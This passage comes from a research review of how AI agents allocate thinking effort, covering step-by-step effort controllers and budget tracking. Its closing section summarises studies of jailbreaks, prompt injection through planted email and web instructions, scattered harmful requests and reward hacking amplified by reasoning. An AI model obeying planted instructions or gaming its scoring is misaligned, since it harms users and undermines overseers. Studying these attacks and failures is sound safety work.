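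In live games, Bailo also replaced the reasoning model with a fixed command to explore, using the same trigger. The player covered as much of the map as with the reasoning model and opened slightly more doors, but died 2.7 times per game instead of 1.3. With three games for each version, that difference may be chance. Most of the improvement in exploration came from interrupting the fast model and sticking to a plan. The reasoning model's own plans often failed at closed doors. Bailo had mentioned in the prompt that some doors need keys, and in 17 of 25 such failures the model wrongly concluded that it needed one.

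### One model with variable effort

The fast and slow parts can use the same model. Wen and colleagues also built AgileThinker from DeepSeek-V3.2 alone, with thinking turned off for the fast part and on for the slow part. On hard games with 8,000 tokens per move, it scored 0.64 at crossing the road, compared with 0.47 without thinking and 0.10 with thinking only. The ranking was the same in the other two games. At 4,000 tokens per move, the version without thinking did slightly better than AgileThinker in two of the three games.

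A simpler alternative to that agent's two processes is to run one model and limit its thinking to the time available. Wen and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the road-crossing game. In the two-part version, the fast part could read only finished plans because Google doesn't reveal the model's reasoning trace.

| Tokens per move | No thinking | Thinking with a matching budget | Fast part plus planner |
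|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 16,000 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 8,000 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

A single model with a thinking budget did as well as the two-part agent when it had plenty of time, but worse than an agent that didn't think at all when time was short. One reason is that Gemini often exceeded its budget, and an agent that is still thinking when the move ends loses its turn. Cutting R1 off at a fixed number of tokens failed in the same way, with an average score of 0.01.

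A model that kept to its thinking budget more reliably might close some of the gap. But a single line of reasoning would still have to finish before it produced an action, while the two-part agent always has a quick answer ready and can improve it as the plan develops. Zilberstein's anytime algorithms have the same property. Having an answer ready matters in a game or a conversation, but when the agent is editing a file that nobody else is changing, the work can wait, and the evidence for a separate fast part is much weaker.

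## Controllers that set thinking time at each step of a task

How long an agent thinks at one step affects later steps, as with the calendar agent's repairs. With three effort settings and ten steps, there are 59,049 ways to assign effort, and nobody knows how good an assignment was until the task ends. Designers of step-by-step controllers therefore need some signal of which steps need more thought. They have used agreement among proposed actions, the lowest effort that reproduces a known good action, the result of the whole task, and the difference between two runs that split at a single step.

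### Agreement among proposed actions

TrACE, from Sethi's *Don't Overthink It* (2026), requires no training. The model first proposes the next action twice. If the proposals match, the agent carries out the action. If they differ, the model keeps proposing until at least 75% of the proposals agree or it reaches a cap of four or eight proposals, and the agent then takes the most common one. After a disagreement, a third proposal can raise agreement only to two thirds, so the model always makes a fourth. With a cap of four, every step therefore takes either two calls or four.

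On 50 school arithmetic problems, a model with three billion parameters got 82% right with TrACE, the same as when it always made four attempts. With a single attempt it got 78% right, or two fewer problems. TrACE averaged 2.68 attempts per problem, so the first two answers disagreed on 17 of the 50.

The multi-step test was a simulated house in which the agent had to find an object and put it in the right place. TrACE used 15 calls per task, compared with 25 for always sampling four proposals per step and about six for sampling one. All three methods succeeded 36.7% of the time, so the extra sampling didn't help, and TrACE only reduced the number of extra calls.

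Sethi found that steps with high agreement occurred more often in successful tasks. This may be because easy tasks produce both agreement and success. The proposals can also all make the same mistake, as can repeated answers to a single question. The method compares actions as text, which suits short commands better than programs, since two programs can do the same thing with different code.

An agent may also have reasoning from earlier turns that still covers the next action. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) measures this by generating the action repeatedly, then looks for a signal that doesn't require repeated generation, which the agent uses to choose between reasoning again and acting directly. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) instead bases this choice on the model's internal state as it develops over the turns.

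*ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026) replaces the fixed agreement threshold with a model's judgement. An orchestrator model reads the answers collected so far, then either sends the question to another independent solver or stops and writes the final answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both orchestrator and solver, accuracy on HLE-Verified, a set of very hard questions, rose from 48% for a single attempt to 56%. A fixed routine that made the model keep revising its answer, with no early stop, scored 58% but used more calls.

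These results provide little evidence of how well the orchestrator decides when to stop. On GPQA Diamond, Claude Haiku scored four points lower as orchestrator than Claude Opus, although it called slightly more solvers. Qin and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator helps mainly by combining the answers well. They tested it only on single questions, not on agent tasks.

*Anytime Verified Agents* (Patel, 2026) describes a controller that divides a user's budget among search, sampling and checking. The controller estimates how uncertain the current answer is and how much reliability each option would add, which approximates the value of computation. In tests with GPT-5 and GPT-4o, it matched the reliability of fixed strategies at lower cost on mathematics, code and questions that require combining several facts.

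### The lowest effort that gets the step right

ARES trains a router to choose low, medium or high effort before each action. The router is a model with 1.7 billion parameters that reads the task, the history and the latest observation. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, produced its training labels as follows:

1. Run the agent on a task several times at high effort and keep the shortest successful trajectory.
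2. At each step of that trajectory, give the agent the recorded history and have it choose the next action three times at each effort setting.
3. Label the step with the lowest setting that gives an equivalent action all three times.
4. Have GPT-5 write a few sentences explaining the label, and train the router to write the explanation followed by the label.

Each label covers one step and assumes that every earlier step went well, so the router doesn't learn to recover from earlier mistakes. To fix this, the researchers also trained the router on whole customer-service tasks with reinforcement learning. A successful task earned 5 points minus the average penalty per step, which was 0.2 for a low-effort step, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. A failed task earned nothing, so the router couldn't gain by failing with little effort.

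The table shows success rates and reasoning tokens per task, with gpt-oss-20b as the agent:

| Test | Always medium | Always high | Router | Router after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 47.3%, 1,198 | 54.8%, 8,756 | 54.8%, 5,677 | 58.5%, 4,141 |
| Airline customer service | 42.0%, 1,961 | 38.0%, 17,472 | 36.0%, 13,577 | 42.0%, 2,653 |
| Web research | 34.0%, 3,590 | 42.7%, 12,276 | 41.3%, 6,781 | – |
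| Using websites | 42.6%, 4,170 | 45.0%, 21,424 | 46.5%, 11,723 | – |

The router came close to the success rate of high effort on all four tests and used 22% to 45% fewer tokens per task. Asking GPT-5 to choose the settings instead, without training, lowered success on the retail tasks to 40.0%. But on the airline tasks, always using medium effort did as well as the best router and used fewer tokens. That test has only 50 tasks, so a four-point difference is two tasks.

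A success earns a reward of 4 points at constant high effort and 4.5 at constant medium effort. At the success rates in the table, high effort earns slightly more on average on the retail tasks (2.19 points against 2.13), and medium effort earns more on the airline tasks (1.89 against 1.52). This helps explain why, after reinforcement learning, the router used many more tokens than constant medium effort on the retail tasks and about as many on the airline tasks.

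This reward averages the penalty over steps, so doubling the number of steps does not in itself increase the penalty, even though the agent has to re-read its history at each step. Yang and colleagues argue that changing one model's effort preserves the cached history, unlike switching models. But gpt-oss prompts put the effort setting before the history, so changing it would make an ordinary cache of the history useless.

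The labels also mark a step as wrong when the agent chooses a different action that would have worked equally well. They give a wrong payment no more weight than a wrong search, although the payment could do far more harm.

### When to write a new plan

An agent can also think at length once and then follow the resulting plan for several steps. In Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, one model makes the decision itself, much as in SR²AM. It starts its output with either a new plan or an action. A new plan is worth writing if

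E[*V*(new plan) − *V*(old plan)] > *C*ₜₒₖₑₙₛ + *C*ₗₐₜₑₙ꜀ᵧ + *C*ₙₒᵢₛₑ

where *V* is the reward the agent can expect from here on. The costs on the right are the tokens in the plan, the delay, and the harm from changing plans too often. The agent never calculates these quantities, and training has to teach it to behave as if it did.

The researchers first had Llama 3.3 70B plan at fixed intervals on two tasks. One was Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive. The other was finding a route through a partly hidden graph. In both, planning every few steps worked better than planning at every step or never. On the graph, the agent that planned at every step also backtracked the most. When asked to plan only when necessary, the model tended to plan either always or never.

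They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,024 Crafter runs by the 70B model. A version trained with the plans played better than one trained on the same actions with the plans removed. In each run, the 70B model had planned at a regular interval, chosen at random between 2 and 12 steps. The runs could therefore show how to write and follow a plan, but not when a new one was needed.

The model had to learn when to plan through reinforcement learning, using the game's reward minus a penalty for tokens in plans. After the training on examples, the model that was allowed to plan did better than the one that wasn't and learned from fewer games, but without that training it did worse. Reinforcement learning also increased how often the planning model abandoned plans appropriately, from 35% of the time to 41%.

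The trained 8B model earned a reward of 0.387, slightly more than the 70B model's 0.379, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. The smaller model had an advantage because only it had trained on Crafter. When the researchers increased the token penalty, the agent wrote fewer and shorter plans without playing much worse. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that it had learned to make some planning decisions without writing them down. Written plans were still useful because a person could write them for the agent. With human plans, it collected diamonds, the game's final goal, which it never did alone.

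### Budgets learned from the final answer

TAB sets a token budget for each turn (Jali, Nayak and Joshi, 2026, *Not All Turns Are Equally Hard*). In the experiments, one model splits a mathematics problem into smaller questions and another solves them in order. Before the solver answers each question, a budgeter model with 1.7 billion parameters reads the question and the conversation so far, then chooses a budget of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. The solver had already been trained to keep to a requested length, using Aggarwal and Welleck's method.

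The budgeter trains on a single reward at the end of the problem:

*r* = *correct* − 0.001 × max(0, *tokens used* − *B*)

where *B* is the target for the whole problem. A right answer that runs 1,000 tokens over the target earns nothing, while tokens saved below it earn no bonus. The budgeter is therefore free to move tokens from easy questions to hard ones as long as the total stays within *B*.

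These are averages over five sets of mathematics problems:

| Budget for each turn | Accuracy | Total tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2,048 | 59.4% | 6,087 |
| Fixed at 4,096 | 65.3% | 11,317 |
| Chosen by an untrained model | 59.1% | 5,803 |
| TAB with *B* = 5,000 | 58.5% | 3,556 |
| TAB with *B* = 8,000 | 62.7% | 5,606 |
| TAB with *B* = 10,000 | 65.8% | 7,798 |

With the largest target, TAB was about as accurate as the largest fixed budget and used 31% fewer tokens, including those written by the budgeter. When it could see all the later questions, it saved another 12% at about the same accuracy. An agent seldom has this information, because what it reads at one step often determines what it must do next.

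TAB with the 5,000-token target got 199 problems wrong that had been answered correctly with budgets chosen by an untrained model. Jali and colleagues attribute this to TAB's smaller budgets, but another 145 answers went from wrong to right, so many of these changes may be due to chance.

The training signal is also imprecise because every budget in a run that ends with the right answer gets the same credit, even if some were far too large. The budgeter therefore needs many runs to learn which choices mattered. The list of questions is fixed from the start and the solver uses no tools, so more thinking at one turn can't make a later turn unnecessary, as it can when it prevents a repair by the calendar agent.

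### Two runs from the same saved state

PORA measures this kind of effect directly. Yan and colleagues save the complete state of a task at some step, including the history, the environment, the agent's memory and the remaining budget. They then run the task to the end twice from that state, with a short thinking allowance at that step in one run and a long one in the other. Both runs then follow the same policy for setting allowances, so a difference between them comes from that one choice or from chance.

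Each pair of runs gives two numbers:

*q* = *Y*ₗ − *Y*ₛ

*g* = (*C*ₛ − *C*ₗ) / max(*C*ₛ, *C*ₗ)

*Y* is the quality of the final result, and *C* is all the processing from the saved step to the end, including repairs and failed requests. The subscripts mark the long and short runs. Suppose the short run of the calendar task needs two repairs and uses 12,000 tokens, while the long run needs none and uses 9,000. If both runs end with the right entry, *q* is 0 and *g* is 0.25, which means that thinking longer saved a quarter of the processing.

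The controller learns to predict *q* and *g* before the agent acts. Its input is 22 numbers that describe the situation. Some come from comparing the meanings of the task, a list of the evidence it requires, and the results so far. Others record failed tool calls, missing evidence, or a pending write. Two small networks turn these numbers into a predicted quality gain *Q* and a predicted saving *G*. The controller has at most 4,960 parameters, which is tiny compared with the model it controls, though it also uses an existing model to convert text into numbers.

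A long thought now may leave too little for later, so the controller puts a price on the remaining budget. Most of the experiments use the limits mentioned earlier: 8,192 thinking tokens, up to twenty steps, and 128 or 1,024 tokens at each. If *b* tokens and *N* steps remain, including the current one, the two measures of pressure are

*O* = (896/*b*) × (*N* − 1)/*N*

*H* = max(0, 128(*N* − 1) − (*b* − 1,024)) / 8,192

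*O* compares the 896 extra tokens of a long thought with what is left, and shrinks as the task nears its end. *H* is above zero if a long thought would leave too little for even a short one at every later step. Both are limited to values between 0 and 1. The controller's score is

*U* = *Q* + 0.05*G* − *p*₁*O* − *p*₂*H*

and it proposes a long thought if *U* is at least 0. Training adjusts the prices *p*₁ and *p*₂, which start at 0.05.

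Suppose that the controller predicts a quality gain of 0.02 and a saving of 0.1 both at the first step and at a repair halfway through the task. By then the agent has used six long thoughts and four short ones. With both prices at 0.05, the decisions are:

| | First step | Repair at step 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens left (*b*) | 8,192 | 1,536 |
| Steps left (*N*) | 20 | 10 |
| Predicted benefit (*Q* + 0.05*G*) | 0.025 | 0.025 |
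| *O* | 0.104 | 0.525 |
| *H* | 0 | 0.078 |
| Charge for budget pressure | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| Score (*U*) | 0.020 | −0.005 |
| Decision | Think long | Think short |

At the repair, the agent still needs 1,152 tokens for the nine short thoughts that follow, but a long thought now would leave only 512. The same predicted benefit therefore justifies a long thought at the start but not at the repair.

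With these settings, the penalty can never exceed 0.1, so a large predicted gain in quality always outweighs it. Other rules also limit the agent to six ordinary long thoughts, plus one for a repair. Since the budget covers six long thoughts and fourteen short ones, *H* stays at zero until the agent has used all six long thoughts and can affect only the repair thought.

This may be why the prices had so little effect in one test. Yan and colleagues replayed 6,245 recorded decisions from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as shopping and messaging. Removing the prices changed 12 of the controller's proposals and only three of the agent's final allowances. Removing the predicted quality gain changed 2,951 proposals and 1,002 final allowances.

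### What PORA gained

To separate the controller's effect from that of the agent around it, the researchers also ran the same agent with the short allowance at every step, and with the long one wherever the rules permitted. The table also includes the best result from six other methods, which used the same model but their own procedures. Three of the settings test whether an agent can answer questions using information it stored in earlier conversations.

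| Setting | Tasks | Always short | Always long | PORA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory as labelled records | 155 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% | 44.5% |
| Memory searched by meaning | 155 | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% | 49.7% |
| Memory as a running summary | 155 | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 63.9% |
| Programming | 126 | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% | 73.0% |
| Retail customer service | 40 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
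| Mathematics | 500 | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| AppWorld | 417 | – | – | 30.9% | 27.3% |

PORA beat other methods on the memory tests by 17 to 33 points, but most of that lead comes from parts of the agent that don't set thinking time. The same agent was already 15 to 30 points ahead when it used the short allowance at every step. A fairer comparison is between PORA and the same agent with a fixed allowance, either short or long. PORA beat the better of the two by at most 6.5 points, and on the running-summary test it scored 81.3%, compared with 83.9% for always using the long allowance. In retail service, PORA solved 29 of the 40 tasks and each fixed allowance solved 28.

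The memory results are also less certain than they would be with 155 independent questions. The questions fall into five groups that share earlier conversations, so the researchers tested whether the gains held across groups. With only five groups, even a method that did better in every one couldn't reach the usual 5% significance level. The lead on AppWorld wasn't statistically significant either.

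The evidence that PORA saves computation is stronger. It solved 93 of the programming problems, compared with 92 for always thinking long, and used 50.6% fewer tokens. In mathematics it solved two more problems and made 31.2% fewer requests. The mathematics test involves only one decision, whether to revise a first draft, so both measures of budget pressure are zero. Its result is therefore evidence for the predictions of *Q* and *G* but not for the prices.

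The controller does seem to learn from the real results of the paired runs. When Yan and colleagues shuffled the results among the programming training examples, the number of problems solved fell from 93 to 83. A controller trained to predict each run's result separately and then take the difference solved 92, which suggests that predicting the difference directly adds little.

The pairs are noisy because each compares a single run with a long thought to a single run with a short one. Suppose a long thought raises the chance of success from 70% to 80%. If the two runs are independent, only the long one will succeed in 24% of pairs, and only the short one in 14%. In the other 62%, both succeed or both fail, so their quality is the same. A few dozen pairs may therefore be misleading, and the AppWorld and memory controllers trained on no more than 24. The final update of the AppWorld controller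 used ten pairs, only two of which differed in quality.

PORA did less well with other models. With Phi-4, it scored 32.3% on the labelled-records test, compared with 33.5% for a fixed short thinking allowance and 34.2% for a fixed long one. With Mistral Small 3.2, it beat both fixed allowances on two memory tests but scored 2.6 points below the long one on the running summary. Each kind of task also needs its own trained controller and an environment that can return to a saved state, which isn't possible in a conversation with a customer.

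### Whether agents track their spending

Agents would have less need for a separate controller if they kept track of their own budgets. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having agents predict, at each step, lower and upper limits on how much more of the budget they would need, and warn the user when they were unlikely to finish. Five leading agents in four environments were consistently too optimistic and kept using up their budgets on tasks that were likely to fail. Agents that were better at the tasks were only somewhat better at judging their budgets, with a correlation of about 0.35.

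Agents can also stop too soon. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 665 runs of seven models on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs the agent ended the work itself, after a median of 32% of the time allowed. Agents checked the clock in only 10.1% of runs. They tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. Runs that continued from a similar score, with the same model and task, gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average.

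The data suggest that expected improvement is a better basis for stopping an agent than time without progress. Lack of progress made an improvement less likely in the next stretch of work, but it didn't make the next improvement smaller. Its size depended on headroom, the distance between the run's best score and what other runs reached. If an improvement has probability *π* in the next stretch and an average size *μ*, continuing for that stretch is worthwhile when the expected gain, *πμ*, outweighs the time it takes. A stalled run with a 5% chance of gaining 30 points has an expected gain of 1.5 points, while a run that is improving often but is near the top, with a 15% chance of gaining 2, has an expected gain of only 0.3.

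In replays of the recorded runs, a controller based on headroom scored 5.9 points higher than the best of several simpler strategies for the same agent time. When the controller used lack of progress instead, it gained less than half as much. But measuring headroom requires other models' scores on the same task, which exist for benchmarks but rarely for a user's own work.

A simpler approach is to tell the agent how much of its budget is left. BATS, a method by Tengxiao Liu and colleagues, gives a search agent its total and remaining number of tool calls. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger budget alone didn't improve the agent's results, but that these counts could help large models when combined with planning and checking. In the PORA experiments, BATS solved 92 of the 126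 programming problems, one fewer than PORA.

Budget information wasn't enough for smaller models. Lamb and colleagues told two Qwen3.5 models their total and remaining budget at every turn of AppWorld tasks. The 9-billion-parameter model solved 37% of the tasks within a 36-step limit, and the 4-billion-parameter model solved 19%. When the budget was in tokens, the larger model stayed within it less than half the time.

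The researchers then trained the models with ten different rewards that depended on the budget. Four of them are:

| Reward | Success within budget | Success over budget | Failure within budget | Failure over budget | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 1 | 1 minus a penalty of up to 1 | 0 | 0 minus a penalty of up to 1 | 2.9 points |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 points |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 6.0 points |
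| Trunc | 1 | Run ends at the limit | 0 | Run ends at the limit | 7.6 points |

At each budget, the gap is how far a reward fell behind the best one in the share of tasks solved within budget. One part of Dual's penalty grows with how often the model exceeds that budget, and another grows with the size of the current overrun.

Gate-Neg generally made the models best at staying within budget, but they solved fewer tasks than with Gate. To see why, suppose an agent near its limit will finish in time with probability *p* if it continues, and will exceed the limit otherwise. Under Gate, continuing is worth *p* and giving up is worth 0, so the agent should always continue. Under Gate-Neg, continuing is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so the agent should give up whenever its chance is below 50%. If the system cuts the agent off at the limit anyway, the user loses nothing by letting it try.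 Gate-Neg makes more sense when nothing enforces the limit and exceeding it has serious consequences.

Trunc did worse than Gate, although both reward only success within the budget. Unlike Trunc, Gate lets the agent continue past the limit during training. Lamb and colleagues think the model learns from the part of these runs past the limit, particularly when another attempt at the same task succeeded in time.

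Under the better rewards, the larger model made about 1.9 app calls per step when it had ten steps and 1.5 to 1.6 when it had 32. A model trained only to succeed made about one call per step regardless of the budget. The better rewards also helped at budgets the models hadn't seen in training and on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. But when the budget limited app calls instead of steps, the number of calls depended mostly on how hard the task was and changed little with the budget.

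Each model learned to manage only one kind of budget. A limit on steps does not restrict thinking, so an agent can stay within the limit by thinking longer at each step.

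## Whether more thinking makes an agent safer

The step-by-step controllers above learn mostly from whether a task succeeded and how much computation it took. Neither measures whether the agent did harm along the way. Suppose the calendar agent opens an email with instructions to delete a colleague's meetings. It may obey if it acts at once. Thinking first may help it recall that it takes instructions from its user and notice that these came from somewhere else, but it may also reason its way to obeying. Experiments have found both effects.

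### Reasoning about the rules

OpenAI trained its early reasoning models to think about safety rules in the hope that this would make them safer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of safety rules written by people, then trains it to reason about them before it answers. In its reasoning trace, the model considers the request, finds the relevant rule and drafts a safer response. In the system card for o1, a report on the model's safety, OpenAI (2024) says the model can reason about these rules when a request may be unsafe.

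This training changes a model's knowledge as well as how it thinks, so a safer model doesn't prove that the thinking made it safer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of thinking by varying only the test-time compute of two models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They didn't train either model against the attacks they tested. In some tests, the models solved arithmetic problems next to text meant to change the answer. In others, they answered questions using web pages that contained planted instructions. With more compute, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero.

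More compute helped little when the rules were open to interpretation. When information had both harmful and ordinary uses, an automated attacker could usually find a request for it that the model would answer, however much compute the model used. Human graders often disagreed about whether these answers broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who may reach better decisions with more time but can't fix a badly written law. A safe response requires that rules exist, that the model knows them, that it can tell instructions from other text, and that it can apply the rules to unfamiliar cases. The researchers found that extra compute helps with applying the rules, and they make no claim about the other requirements.

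They also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its rules, without telling them which of five compute levels they faced. After collecting 20 successful attacks at each level, the researchers tried them on the other levels:

| Compute level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

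Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest thinking level as at the lowest, but they still got through. The middle three levels barely differed.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that more reasoning can also make smaller open models more robust, but only if the reasoning trace stays hidden. When the trace was accessible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust, possibly because a longer trace has more places for harmful content to appear. If each 1,000 tokens had a 2% chance of containing harmful content, a 10,000-token trace would have an 18% chance, even if the final answer were a refusal.

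### Harm spread over a long text

Thinking can help more when the harm isn't obvious. In *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into pieces and scattered them through long texts, so that the aim became clear only when a model combined them. They scored safety as the share of responses that another model judged not to have fully carried out the harmful aim. In texts of 64,000 tokens, models averaged 95% when the whole request appeared in one place and 42% when they had to combine the pieces.

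Raising a model's reasoning effort made it safer, but models that reason better in general were not reliably safer. Averaged over all text lengths, gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. At 64,000 tokens, the scores were 12%, 40% and 63%. The model used an average of 599 thinking tokens at high effort, compared with 220 at medium. Moving the pieces to different parts of the text made little difference, which suggests that the model could find them but often failed to judge what they meant together.

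Only the effort setting changed, so the higher setting caused the improvement. But all the requests in this test were harmful, so a model that began refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, would also have scored higher.

### When a model decides to refuse

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, counted both complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones as mistakes. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether a model would refuse, using only its activations at the first token of the trace. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the probe correctly identified the refusal 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The first word the model wrote predicted refusal much less accurately.

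An early prediction doesn't by itself make the thinking useless. If a request is plainly harmful, any sound reasoning will end in a refusal, so the outcome is predictable from the start. The researchers therefore also cut traces short and had the model answer eight times from each partial trace. If a share *q* of the answers are refusals, the score

4*q*(1 − *q*)

is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. It averaged less than 0.2 once the model had written a fifth of its trace, so later reasoning rarely changed the decision. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Most of these switches, 71% to 92%, had no significant effect on the answer.

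The most direct test of whether thinking helps compared the same models with and without it. The models' usual decisions stayed the same on 70% to 97% of requests, and none of the four models got better at both refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. With thinking, gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more requests of both kinds, while Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply with more of both.

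Some of gpt-oss-120b's improvement on scattered requests may come from general caution, since the smaller gpt-oss model became more cautious about everything. But gpt-oss-120b may also have become better at recognising harm, because a scattered request gives it something to work out. Ri and colleagues did not test such requests. They also tested only open models of moderate size, so larger ones may behave differently.

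### What training puts into the thinking

Training a model on harmless reasoning examples can make it less safe. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning. The share of 300 harmful requests that the models carried out rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the three-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the seven-billion-parameter model.

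After the training, probes on the models' activations could still separate harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy, but this internal distinction no longer reliably led to a refusal. A second set of probes, which had predicted refusals before the training, now did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

The comparison is between models before and after training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of thinking longer. Other evidence suggests that the training made the models less safe. The researchers did not find the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter version, in two models from other developers, or with another set of examples. They also restored safety in the two affected models by adding a training penalty that kept the activations linked to refusal from drifting. The models still reasoned about as well as before, so refusing did not require them to reason much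 worse.

Extra thinking may also strengthen a bad habit that a model learned in training. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing what the designer wanted. They trained three models on ordinary instructions mixed with different shares of reward-hacking examples. They used the models' activations to estimate how strongly each was reward hacking, with and without written reasoning.

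When 5% or 10% of the training examples showed reward hacking, reasoning strengthened this internal signal in the Llama and Falcon models. In Qwen, the effect was weaker or reversed. At 50% or 90%, the signal was already strong and reasoning added little. Models trained only on ordinary instructions showed no such increase, so reasoning alone didn't cause it.

The researchers compared each model with itself, so a difference in training can't explain the stronger signal. But a stronger signal doesn't necessarily mean more reward hacking in the answers. The researchers also averaged the signal over the reasoning when there was some and over the answer when there wasn't, so they compared different kinds of text. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour is evidence for something similar, since it looked up published fixes far more often at high effort.

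Training can make thinking more useful for safety. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra test-time compute protects a model more when the parts of an attack resemble its training data. In the paper's experiments, extra compute protected already robust models more than less robust ones. A developer may therefore get more safety from each thinking token by first training the model on attacks similar to those it will face.

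### Instructions planted in an agent's inputs

An agent also has to handle text from strangers, such as the email in the calendar example. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied when agents decide to follow instructions planted in such text. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, workplace messaging, office work and travel. They replayed each task up to the step where the agent first read the planted instruction, then ran the rest several times from that same point, with thinking on or off.

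If outcomes differ between situations but not between runs of the same situation, the agent's decision was already fixed when it read the instruction. Let *p* be the chance that the agent obeys in a given situation, and *m* the average of *p* over all situations. The share of the variation in outcomes that is fixed at reading is

*V* = Var(*p*) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

Suppose the agent obeys 90% of the time in one of two situations and 10% in the other. The average is 50% and the variance of *p* is 0.16, so *V* is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. If the agent always obeyed in one and never in the other, *V* would be 1.

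| Agent and tasks | Obeyed, thinking off | Obeyed, thinking on | *V*, thinking off | *V*, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four sets | 42% | 32% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 94% | 69% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 6% | 51% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and messaging | 62% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.39 |

Without thinking, Qwen3-8B's decision was nearly settled once it had read the instruction, but with thinking, much more of the decision depended on what the agent wrote next. In the banking tasks with thinking, the share of the decision already settled rose from 0.66 just after the agent read the instruction to 0.78 after 30% of the reasoning, 0.84 after half and 0.87 after 70%.

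This seems to contradict the finding that refusals are largely fixed at the start, and both studies tested Qwen3-8B. However, their measurements are closer than their conclusions suggest. On Ri and colleagues' scale, the banking runs would score about 0.2 after 30% of the reasoning, which is near the upper limit they reported after 20%. A decision can be mostly settled early in the reasoning and still depend on the first few hundred tokens.

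The experiment gives good evidence that thinking itself changes what an agent does, since both versions start from the same situation. For Qwen3-8B, Jia and colleagues also checked that the different sampling settings used for thinking didn't cause the change. Thinking helped the Qwen3 models but hurt the other two in the table, and it is unclear why. In some of Zaremba and colleagues' tests, adding a little compute at first made attacks more successful, apparently because the model needed it to carry out what the attacker wanted. Something similar may have happened with Nemotron, which rarely obeyed without thinking.

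The amount of thinking doesn't explain the differences between attacks either. With one style of planted text, thinking cut the rate at which Qwen3-8B obeyed it on the banking tasks from 60% to 38%. With another, the rate fell only from 36% to 29%, although the agent typically wrote 1,100 to 1,200 tokens of reasoning in both cases. The researchers suggest that thinking matters more when the planted text creates a real conflict for the agent to weigh, but they haven't tested that explanation directly.

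### Errors that vary from run to run

Thinking can also change the kind of mistakes a model makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same when the model repeats a task, such as always picking the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers define the model's incoherence as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when all of the model's errors are consistent, to 1, when none are. A model that steadily pursues a harmful goal would have low incoherence, while one that fails unpredictably would have high incoherence.

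Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time to one question about being disconnected. In earlier tests by Gema and colleagues, its stated views on that subject had also shifted with longer thinking.

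Harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and less consistent answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. When a model chose how long to think, the longer half of its attempts had much higher incoherence than the shorter half, with about the same accuracy. But when the researchers asked the models to think longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

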